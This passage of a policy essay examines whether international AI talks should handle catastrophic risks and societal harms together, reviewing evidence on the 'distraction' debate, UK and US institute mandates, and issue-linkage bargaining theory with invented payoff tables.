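Catastrophic risks can also cause societal harm. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and government institutes now treat a major terrorist attack that uses AI as a credible concern. Such an attack could close businesses and hospitals, and the political reaction might last much longer than the damage. A frightened government might require identity checks for chatbot users, monitor their questions or ban open-weight models. Those measures could make another attack harder, but identity checks and monitoring would reduce privacy, and a ban would take free tools away from researchers and companies in poorer countries. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that emergency measures to stop an AI system that had escaped control would cause extreme harm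 to society, in addition to the harm from the incident itself.

Measures taken in advance also have drawbacks. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports a dispute over export controls on a group of models from the American company Anthropic. The security leaders complained that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage. If they are right, the controls took away some of the safety they were supposed to provide.

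Delegates who discuss only dangerous capabilities may still decide societal questions, such as who can use a model and whose messages a government can read. They could check each proposed measure for its effects on rights and access without adding every societal harm to the agenda.

### A model with two factors

The calculation below uses invented numbers to show why the causal argument matters. Let *p* be the chance of a serious attack during some period, and *q* the chance that institutions fail to contain it if it happens. The risk of an uncontained attack is then *p* × *q*.

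| Situation | *p*: serious attack | *q*: failure to contain it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Narrow agreement | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Narrow agreement, distrust doubles *q* | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| No agreement, distrust doubles *q* | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The narrow agreement halves the chance of an attack and so halves the risk. But if people then trust their institutions less and ignore official warnings, attacks become harder to contain, *q* doubles and the risk returns to 0.02. In that case, critics of narrow agendas would be right that the agreement's benefit has disappeared.

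In the last row, the agreement achieves nothing only if it causes the distrust or uses up effort that would have prevented it. If distrust would have grown anyway, the agreement still halves the risk, from 0.04 to 0.02, and their argument doesn't apply. In general, an agreement that multiplies *p* by *a* and *q* by *b* reduces the risk only when *a* × *b* is less than 1.

An agreement could plausibly raise *q* by leaving countries out. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization, partly because companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute weakened the world's defence against a pandemic. Restrictions on AI could have a similar effect if they also restricted defenders. A control that cut *p* from 0.10 to 0.08 but raised *q* from 0.20 to 0.30 would increase the risk from 0.020 to 0.024.

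There is good reason to take the second factor seriously, whatever its value. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) observes that building a technology into critical infrastructure leaves society more vulnerable to its failure. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away and called for a response from the whole of society, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'Act now'*. In October, a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, which became known as "Black October", put emergency cybersecurity teams under strain, but *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) took the strain as a sign that the system was working.

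But that episode concerns the number of skilled people available to fix software. It is evidence that the ability to contain attacks matters, but it provides little evidence about whether discrimination or unemployment reduces that ability. Public trust probably matters more in a pandemic, when millions of people have to cooperate, than in a cyberattack, which specialists can often contain without the public's help.

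### When connected problems can be handled apart

Almost everything in a society affects almost everything else, at least slightly. If any link between two issues required negotiating them together, governments would have to negotiate everything at once. One way to think about this problem comes from the economist Herbert Simon (1962), who in *The Architecture of Complexity* called a system nearly decomposable when the links between its parts are weak but not negligible compared with the links inside each part.

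His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours the temperature is nearly even within each room, although one room may be much warmer than the next. After several days it is nearly even throughout the building. Each part therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and is affected by them only in aggregate in the long run. Someone studying one room needs to know how warm the other rooms are, but not the temperature of every cubicle.

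In Simon's illustrative figures, heat passes between neighbouring cubicles in the same room at a rate of 100, and between cubicles in different rooms at a rate of 1 or 2. Nobody has comparable figures for AI risks, but it still helps to distinguish strong links from weak ones. Biased hiring software has hardly any effect on whether a laboratory can order dangerous DNA, so governments can deal with the two separately. Trust in health authorities has a much larger effect on whether a country can contain an epidemic. The time span also matters, because a two-year negotiation on DNA orders can treat the labour market as roughly fixed, while a plan for the next thirty years can't.

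Simon made an important exception for consumption, which has such strong links to most other parts of the economy that an economist can't treat it in isolation. The chain that Kulveit and colleagues describe includes consumption, because people who lose their wages also lose their power as consumers. Political organisations also connect otherwise separate parts of a system. *Complex systems* (2011) gives the example of a business lobby that influences both a government's policy and a healthcare company's strategy. Near-decomposability is therefore a reasonable argument for separate talks on pathogens, but a poor one for leaving job loss and concentrated power out of a discussion of gradual disempowerment.

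Even a strong causal link between societal harms and catastrophic risks does not mean that one negotiation has to cover both. Malnutrition makes measles more deadly, but governments can run a vaccination campaign without agreeing on farm policy, as long as someone works on nutrition. Similarly, the two-factor model gives governments a reason to strengthen their institutions, but they can do that through national policy or in another forum. They may also have bargaining reasons to combine the issues, but those are separate from the causal ones.

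### Shared and distinct remedies

A more practical test is whether the same measure would address both societal harms and catastrophic risks. If so, separate talks may duplicate effort or produce incompatible rules. Combining the talks adds much less when the two require different measures.

| Remedy | Against catastrophic risk | Against societal harm |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Can the model help make a weapon or resist a shutdown? | Does it discriminate or manipulate users? |
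| Incident reporting | Warns others of an attack or a loss of control | Reveals patterns, such as repeated wrongful accusations |
| Outside audits | Check a developer's safeguards | Check how an employer or public office uses AI |
| Pathogen screening | Helps stop dangerous DNA orders | Little direct use |
| Labour policy | Mainly relevant to gradual disempowerment | Supports people who lose work |
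| Anti-discrimination law | Little direct use | Lets people challenge unfair decisions |

The first three remedies apply to both catastrophic risks and societal harms, but some details differ. Testing whether a model can help someone work with a pathogen requires biologists, and publishing the full results could help an attacker. Discrimination tests require information about the people affected, who have good reason to want the results made public. A single reporting system could receive both kinds of incident, provided it handled cyberattacks much faster than patterns of biased decisions.

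Pathogen screening, labour policy and anti-discrimination law depend on different experts and different authorities. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check requests for dangerous sequences without expertise in employment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also matches measures to particular risks, such as DNA screening for biological threats, response plans for cyberattacks and media literacy for harmful AI-generated content. It finds that current efforts to make societies more resilient are uneven and largely untested. Testing before release would not be enough to address gradual loss of control. Chin concludes that much of the work would have to come after AI is in use, by managing its place in society and making sure people can meet their basic needs.

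Kasirzadeh considers a strict division between social and existential risks unsound, yet she proposes different oversight for decisive risks and accumulating harms. Decisive risks would fall under central oversight of advanced AI, with international monitoring similar to that for nuclear weapons. For accumulating harms, a network of bodies would each monitor one sector and share their findings.

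## Whether attention to one group of risks reduces attention to the other

Kasirzadeh's two kinds of oversight would both need staff, money and political support. The distraction claim is that talk of AI catastrophes uses up resources that would otherwise go to addressing harms people are already suffering. But if ministers at a summit spend two hours on loss of control, they have not necessarily taken that time from discrimination, because they might otherwise have discussed chip factories.

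If catastrophic risks and societal harms compete for a fixed amount of attention, any increase in attention to catastrophic risks reduces attention to societal harms by the same amount. If they do not compete, attention to societal harms stays the same. It could also rise, if concern about one group of risks raises concern about the other. Nobody has measured the size of this effect among diplomats, but people on both sides of the argument often write as if they knew it.

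### Who accuses whom

In 2023 hundreds of industry leaders and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender replied in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that company laboratories use weak research to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" while AI contributes to wrongful arrests, wage theft and discrimination in housing. Bender, Timnit Gebru and two other researchers had already made a similar complaint about an open letter calling for a pause in AI research. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their view that hype "steers the discourse" towards imagined digital minds. These arguments assume, as an essay in Undark put it, that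 "money and attention are finite".

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, took a milder position at the Bletchley summit. The joint statement in *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* asked governments to regulate "the full range of risks". The signatories argued that the laws and regulators needed for today's harms would also help address later ones. On that view, the two groups of concerns don't compete much, but the order of work matters. The signatories did complain that seats at the summit were scarce, since the organisers had invited only a few civil society groups.

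Those who worry most about catastrophe make the opposite accusation, that a wide agenda takes attention from the gravest risks. Euronews (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit of February 2025 a "missed opportunity" because it had not done more about artificial general intelligence. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* records that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign the summit's declaration. According to the institute, its president, Max Tegmark, has accused large technology companies of drawing attention away from existential risk to delay regulation, and has compared them to the tobacco industry.

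Hanna and Bender think companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation, while Tegmark thinks they avoid the subject for the same reason. Companies may well differ in this. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said current problems deserved full attention, which is close to what the industry's critics were asking for.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out a formal version of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, and tested its premises. In their reconstruction, such talk distracts by feeding hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, allowing companies to direct those debates towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for future systems.

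Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the premises of the argument that attention to catastrophic risks reduces attention to current harms. Funding for generative AI had risen nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues do allow for some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may do little against a system that pursues its own goals.

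Their evidence comes mostly from American lawmaking and companies, and one of them works at the Future of Life Institute. They also accept that the Bletchley summit emphasised existential risk, and say this is to be expected in international settings, just as climate summits prioritise warming over air pollution. That is a small concession in a debate about national policy, but for international talks it comes close to granting the critics' factual point, though not their objection to it.

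### What might run out

"Attention" covers several resources, and some can grow much more easily than others.

| Resource | Can the total grow? | What competition would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Yes, people can worry more about everything | Readers of extinction stories care less about bias |
| Ministers' time | Hardly at all within one meeting | A session on weapons replaces one on jobs |
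| Places in small delegations | Slowly, and at a cost | The only AI official attends the safety session and misses the one on access |
| Research money | Yes, over several years | A fixed grant budget moves from discrimination to loss of control |
| Lines in a declaration | Easily on paper, if governments agree | Negotiators trade a sentence on rights for one on testing |

The trade-off is easiest to calculate for ministers' time. If a summit divides six hours of plenary sessions equally among four topics, each gets 90 minutes, and adding a fifth topic reduces that to 72 minutes. The organisers can avoid the cut by running sessions in parallel, but this mostly disadvantages small delegations, because a government with one AI official must choose between sessions, while a government with twelve can cover them all.

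Recorded participation in the summits grew from 100 at Bletchley to over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi, according to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (2026). The summits can evidently make room for many more researchers, companies and campaigners, but higher attendance doesn't give ministers more time.

### An experiment on public concern

The best evidence concerns the first row of the table. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, recruited through the platform Prolific and balanced for ideology and gender. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. The third, in June, had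 4,800 in the United States.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes (studies 1 and 3), and how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be (studies 2 and 3).

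The table gives the effects of reading the existential headlines, in points on the scale used. The last column shows the *P* value corrected for the number of tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
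| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

In the first study, headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of both catastrophic and immediate harm. The rise for immediate harm (0.18) was about 0.6 times the rise for catastrophic harm (0.28), whereas distraction would have produced a fall. In the third study, the rise for immediate harm was weaker and was not statistically significant after correction.

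The exception is the 0.42-point drop in the perceived impact of immediate harm, which fits the distraction claim but missed the conventional cutoff for statistical significance by 0.001. The drop did not reappear in the larger third study, so it may have been due to chance. Still, "do not distract" in the paper's title is firmer than the results justify. Hoes and Gilardi are more careful in the text, where they report no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

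Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally.

The experiments tested a single exposure to a few headlines, so they can't show the effect of years of such coverage. More importantly for diplomacy, participants rated the risks on a scale and could give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas a minister with one speaking slot has to choose between them. The study is good evidence that fear of extinction doesn't make people indifferent to discrimination, but it provides very little evidence about how officials divide a fixed budget or agenda.

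No independent replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, still calls the distraction question contested. It sets Hoes and Gilardi's result against an argument that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible, and treats institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention as open questions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) adds some indirect support for Hoes and Gilardi's result. It tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when campaigns talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation. If such warnings don't hold the public's attention, they are unlikely to draw much of it away from other issues.

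### When experts have to choose

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which European specialists faced a choice closer to the one a minister faces. Of the 203 people invited, 29 answered at least one of the two rounds, with 22 answering the first and 19 the second. Most were academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks or non-governmental organisations, and very few were from industry. The paper came out in December 2025, but the answers date from April to June 2024.

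Asked about the next two decades, 18% of the first-round panel, or four people, expected AI's risks to be extreme. The typical answer was one step lower, "significant". The experts then chose up to three risks to democratic societies:

- 12 of the 22 (55%) named the concentration of power in AI companies.
- 10 (46%) named disinformation and related manipulation of voters.
- 9 (41%) named bias and discrimination.
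- 7 (32%) named unemployment and inequality, and as many named the erosion of citizens' knowledge.
- 5 (23%) named the safety and security of advanced AI.

The experts could choose at most three options, so the options competed, and advanced AI safety did badly. But the question's wording favored societal harms, since someone who fears an engineered pandemic might not list it as a risk to *democratic* societies. When the same experts ranked five tasks for AI governance, the safety of advanced models tied for second, just behind transparency and fairness. With 22 respondents, two different answers would change any of these figures by nine percentage points.

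In the second round, the panel leaned against making advanced AI the primary focus of international cooperation, with an average answer of 2.7 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). One policymaker found talk of safety partly reductive but also saw it as "the framework that can enable international cooperation". That person had a bargaining reason to accept a narrow agenda despite disagreeing with how it portrays AI.

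### What official texts and news coverage contain

In two studies, published texts show little sign that warnings of catastrophe have crowded out other subjects. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that, in a large sample of news coverage, societal risks made up 31.1% of cases (14,824) and existential risks 3.5% (1,647). Even if every existential case had displaced a societal one, there would otherwise have been only about 11% more societal cases. Reports by AI committees in US states show a similar imbalance. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that 44% of them mentioned misinformation and none mentioned AI systems pursuing their own goals.

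International texts are harder to use as evidence. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) examined 13 instruments, including those of the OECD, UNESCO and the EU, and coded six of them by hand. It identified 75 concepts, of which 18 appeared in all six. The OECD's 2019 recommendation contained 39 and the EU's AI Act 59, so one text can evidently mention many subjects. But a mention may be one word or a whole chapter, and four of the six texts are older than the first AI summit, so the count can't show whether the summits displaced any subjects.

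African governments' texts suggest that a focus on development, rather than on another group of risks, may be what reduces attention to AI risks. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African states and the African Union, and separately assessed 14 AI strategies. All 14 strategies put high emphasis on development, while six put low emphasis on safety. Where safety appeared, it mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Concentrated power and the risks of increasingly capable AI received little attention.

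Ethiopia's strategy scored medium-high for safety, but its speeches scored low. A strategy has room for many subjects, so a paragraph on one of them is poor evidence that anyone spent time on it. Speeches reflect what ministers want the audience to remember.

The emphasis on development may reflect a sensible ranking by governments that are short of money and plan to fund safety later. Iluobe and Selvan partly accept this but point out that disinformation and misuse of surveillance have already reached African countries. They regard near-term and longer-term risks as complementary.

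Both groups of risks have also competed with economic growth for attention at the summits. In the Euronews report on Paris, Amodei wanted more on artificial general intelligence, and another critic wanted more on the global South's access to computing power. Both were disappointed by the summit, where leaders preferred to talk about accelerating progress, according to CSIS. A year later, 91 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which uses neither "risk" nor "safety", according to CEPA's *AI Summitry Growth Beats Safety*. The declaration still touches on the subject, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* quotes a passage about "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". When both groups of concerns lose attention to investment, dropping one from the agenda doesn't guarantee that the other will regain any.

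### What a mandate leaves out

An institution's mandate can exclude a subject regardless of public concern about it. On 14 February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

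The announcement may have described an existing division of labour, although it looks like one group of concerns displacing the other. Ten days later, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament that the institute's new name reflected priorities the team had always had. In the written statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) added that the department dealt with bias elsewhere, through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. Neither the announcement nor the statement includes a budget for either kind of work, so it is unclear whether these other programmes were a serious alternative or just a place to refer questions about bias.

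Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said he was deeply concerned about the narrower mandate in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, raised a different concern in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), warning that superficial checks in the name of security could clear systems for military use before they were ready. If so, the mandate might not even serve security well.

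The new mandate also did not follow the line between catastrophic and societal harm. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems that included AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Such images are a societal harm by almost any definition, and the mandate covered them because they are a crime. The institute's researchers also continued to study effects on society. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them from the institute, tested how well chatbots could change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Political manipulation was evidently not among the topics that the press release excluded.

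In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biosecurity threats and chemical weapons. Its mandate still included some of the gravest dangers after "safety" was dropped from its name, so measuring attention by names or slogans would give the wrong result in this case.

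These changes matter for international work because the institutes supply staff and evidence for it. A government whose testing institute has no experts on discrimination can still send some from another ministry if it chooses to, but the two teams may never have worked together.

### When attention is a fixed sum

Attention to one group of risks is most likely to reduce attention to the other when the total is set in advance and cannot grow before a deadline. Examples are the last night of negotiations on a two-page declaration and a small country's single seat. The trade-off is weaker in a five-year research programme, where there is time for new topics to attract funders and for new specialists to train. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for AI ethics organisations as concern about extinction rose. This is consistent with a growing total, but nobody knows how much those organisations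 would have received without that concern.

Total attention to AI can also grow at the expense of other issues. If a foreign minister spends twice as long on AI because of a cyberattack, both groups of concerns may get more attention while climate or health gets less. People who work only on AI would see no competition for attention.

Shared remedies such as incident reporting further reduce the competition, because the same money serves both groups of concerns. In the same week, the ratio Δ*S*/Δ*C* could therefore be positive for public concern and for a shared reporting system, but close to −1 for the final hour of a summit. Organisers can change some of these ratios by paying for more delegates, circulating drafts earlier or giving a topic its own day, but a country with one AI official gains little from an extra session unless that official is free to attend.

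## What adding or dropping issues does to a negotiation

Adding issues to a negotiation takes up more of ministers' time but gives governments more to trade. A country that would lose from an agreement on testing AI models may sign it anyway if the same package contains something it wants. But one unacceptable clause can also block a package that everyone would otherwise have signed. Scholars have studied both effects of issue linkage since the 1970s, mostly in talks on trade, alliances, the oceans and the environment, so their findings apply to AI only by analogy.

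### Trades that fail one at a time

Many of the best-known linkages of the 1970s were exercises of power. Around 1970, Richard Nixon tied the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since the Second World War, to Japanese limits on textile exports, and Japan gave in. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) drew on the economics of exchange to argue that linkage could also benefit both sides. Like two people trading goods, two governments can both gain by trading concessions if each values what it gets more than what it gives up.

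Negotiators could often use side payments instead of linking issues. A side payment is a benefit, such as money, that one party gives another to accept a deal it would otherwise refuse. But few governments like to be seen paying for a signature. Vaaßen summarises Tollison and Willett as arguing that, when side payments are not available, linking issues can remove a dispute over who gains.

The payoffs in this two-country example are invented. Country X has large AI companies and much to lose from an attack. Country Y has little computing power, and testing would cost it money and open its data centres to inspectors. Each country's payoff without a deal is zero, and it signs only if a deal would give it more.

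| Agreement | Country X | Country Y | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for catastrophic misuse | +6 | −2 | +4 |
| Sharing computing power | −3 | +5 | +2 |
| Testing and computing power | +3 | +3 | +6 |
| Rules on online speech | −5 | +1 | −4 |
| All three | −2 | +4 | +2 |

Country Y would reject an agreement on testing alone because it would lose from it, and country X would reject an agreement on sharing computing power alone for the same reason. If the two issues are combined, each country gains 3. If Y then insists on adding rules for online speech, X would end up with −2 and refuse the whole package, including the parts it wanted.

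Y would do better to drop the speech rules than to pay X to accept the larger package. Y could cover the payment, since its gain of 4 is more than X's loss of 2, but after paying slightly more than 2 it would keep slightly less than 2. Dropping the speech rules would give it 3.

In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) analysed such moves in a range of international cases. Adding or removing an issue can create or destroy a zone of possible agreement, meaning a set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. It can also give the more powerful party a one-sided gain. Suppose X loses only 2 from the speech rules. The full package would then give X +1 and Y +4. X would still prefer the smaller package, but if Y convincingly refuses to sign it, X does better by accepting the full package than by walking away. The agreement would then include the speech rules, even though X loses more from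 them than Y gains.

The same arithmetic applies to adding parties. In one of Sebenius's examples, the owner of a business with an uncertain future value is willing to sell, but the only buyer is more risk-averse and offers too little. If several identical buyers split the purchase, each carries less of the risk. To use invented numbers, suppose the business has an expected value of 100 and the owner wants at least 90, but a single buyer takes off 20 for risk and would pay only 80. Under Sebenius's assumptions, the total discount falls in proportion to the number of buyers, so four buyers would together take off only 5 and could pay up to 95. Governments could share the risk of an expensive joint testing centre in a similar way.

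The table leaves out two difficulties. First, it adds up the payoffs from separate issues, but real issues affect one another. If X fears that Y's army will use the computing power, X's loss from sharing it might rise from 3 to 7, and the two-part package would leave X at −1. Second, Y receives the computing power once, whereas testing has to continue for years, so Y could take the machines and then lose interest in the tests. X could reduce that risk by supplying computing time in instalments, but this would make Y suspicious.

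### Real connections and convenient ones

Whether a linkage looks like a fair trade or a hold-up depends partly on whether the two issues seem connected. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, discussed three kinds of linkage:

- Tactical linkage joins unrelated issues to extract a concession, as Nixon did with textiles.
- Substantive linkage rests on shared knowledge that one problem affects the other.
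- Fragmented linkage holds a coalition together, because its members support one another's demands without being sure how the issues connect.

In AI talks, delegations will often disagree about whether two issues are connected in substance or linked only for bargaining. Researchers have proposed plausible ways in which disinformation or job loss could make a catastrophe worse, but nobody has measured these effects well. A government that wants rules on discrimination in return for supporting rules on pathogens may sincerely believe that the two belong together, while its counterpart may see the discrimination rules only as a concession needed to win that support.

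Better evidence would help, though perhaps less than researchers hope. Haas discusses the 1970s talks on stabilising commodity prices, where developing countries linked many products in one programme. The political scientist Robert Rothstein thought they did so only to keep their varied group united. He also found that rich and poor countries agreed on many of the economic arguments but disagreed about whether to act on them, because one side wanted efficiency and the other equity.

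Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, argue that governments have little reason to combine issues when progress on one also helps with the other, because they get that benefit even if the talks are separate. Governments have more reason to combine issues when progress on one makes the other worse, because the damage has to be limited. Johnson and Urpelainen tested this on environmental agreements, not on technology or security.

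If they are right, remedies that help with both catastrophic risks and societal harms, such as incident reporting, are a weaker argument for a wide agenda than they first appear. A stronger argument is that a remedy for one problem can worsen another, for example when limits on access to dangerous models also hamper defenders.

### What linkage has achieved

The evidence for linkage long consisted mostly of case studies, and successful deals attract more study than failed ones. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) collected data on both successful and failed negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945. Poast compared similar negotiations with and without an offer to link trade and found that the offer substantially raised the chance of agreement, by 36 percentage points in one estimate.

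That is a large effect, but an alliance negotiation usually involves a few governments that already have a common enemy. Climate talks are closer to the AI summits in size and variety. Jepsen (2011), in *Fra konflikt til kompromis*, found that linkage contributed to agreements on technology, deforestation, adaptation and finance, but less to an agreement on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which was the purpose of the talks. Supporters of a narrow AI agenda could fairly worry that linkage would likewise bring progress on training courses and research exchanges but very little on dangerous models.

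### When every issue needs agreement

Touval, in *Multilateral Negotiation*, describes talks among many parties as normally aiming for an agreement acceptable to all participants. Suppose a conference has five issues, each with an 80% chance of success, and can adopt only a complete package. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five succeed is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

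An agreement on dangerous models that had an 80% chance of success on its own now has a 33% chance because it is tied to the other issues. To bring it back to 80%, linkage would have to raise the chance for each issue to about 96%. That may happen when the issues form a good trade, as in the example of testing and computing power, but it is less likely when delegations have just added their favourite subjects.

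Treating the issues as independent is unrealistic, however, because relations between the main powers affect all of them at once. If each issue has a 95% chance of agreement in a good year and 65% in a bad one, and good and bad years are equally likely, the average is still 80%, but the chance of agreeing on the full package rises to about 44%. The assumption of independence becomes absurd when applied to countries. If each of the UN's 193 members had an independent 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only 14% of the time. Yet the General Assembly adopts many resolutions without a vote every year, because governments follow their allies, avoid standing alone and soften the wording until no one dislikes it enough to object.

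Governments also don't have to accept or reject a whole package. In the original example, a conference that could drop one failing issue would succeed about 74% of the time. Delegations may also accept a text with reservations, move a subject into an optional protocol or postpone it. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, use the term "tie-in" for a requirement that agreements span several issues. A tie-in prevents governments from accepting only the parts they like, but it also prevents them from setting aside an issue that blocks agreement.

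The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is the standard warning against negotiating many issues together. Its negotiators spent a decade on fishing, navigation, pollution, coastal zones and deep seabed mining. Sebenius blamed the length of the talks on nearly universal participation, decisions by consensus, a comprehensive agenda and the aim of a single "package deal", in a passage reproduced in *Sebenius on climate change* (2011). Haas had earlier called the linkage "premature" because Haas saw little connecting the issues except that they lay on or under the water. *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) quotes Haas's passage but strongly disagrees with it.

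At the end, President Reagan refused to sign the convention because of its rules on seabed mining. *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* recounts that another twelve years passed before consultations seemed to have removed the obstacles to general membership. The United States has still not joined, but it accepts most of the convention's navigation rules as customary law. It therefore kept much of what it wanted from the package without accepting the part it disliked, which smaller countries can rarely do.

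A broad subject and nearly universal participation don't always make talks slow. Negotiators finished the 1992 UN climate convention in about 15 months, though it set no binding emission cuts for any country.

Adding issues also adds administrative work. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that Tollison and Willett, and also Sebenius, warned of higher transaction costs, meaning the time and effort needed to reach a deal. Much of that effort goes into bargaining at home. Spector (1992), in *International Environmental Negotiation*, describes how ministries such as finance, trade, defence and science must settle their conflicts before a delegation can present a firm position, and how many then insist on sending a representative. For AI, adding speech, labour and policing would bring in the ministries of culture, employment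 and justice.

### Many members or demanding commitments

A wide agenda can attract more countries, but many diplomats and scholars fear that more members mean weaker commitments. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains this fear with a model by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. In the model, eleven countries, ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most, vote on a single limit for all. The sixth country, in the middle, gets its preferred limit. If only the first five countries form the group, the third gets its preferred limit, which is much stricter.

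Gilligan's reply is that this result depends on giving every member the same limit. In Gilligan's own model, one country proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member, and the others accept or reject it. Country *i*'s satisfaction is

*U*ᵢ = −(*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)² − Σ *x*ⱼ²,

where *x*ᵢ is its own pollution, *z*ᵢ is the amount it would choose if left alone, and the sum covers the pollution of all the other countries. Each country therefore dislikes cutting its own pollution and dislikes everyone else's pollution. The proposer has to offer the others enough to make them sign and to stop them cheating later, but has no reason to offer more.

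In one numerical example, four countries would each choose a pollution level of 1, and a fifth would choose 2. The table shows the levels with no treaty, with a treaty for all five and with a treaty that leaves out the heavy polluter.

| Country | No treaty | Five members | Four members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the proposer | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 5, the heavy polluter | 2.00 | 1.34 | 2.00 |
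| Total | 6.00 | 2.18 | 3.47 |

When countries have different obligations, including the least willing country makes the treaty deeper as well as broader, because countries 2, 3 and 4 cut more. They benefit from that country's modest reduction, so the proposer can ask them for deeper cuts and they will still be willing to sign.

The weak point in Gilligan's argument is country 5's reason for joining. Country 5 would be better off staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts while making none. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that talks continue without a treaty if any invited country refuses. Gilligan acknowledges that this is a limitation, because real treaties usually take effect once enough countries have ratified them.

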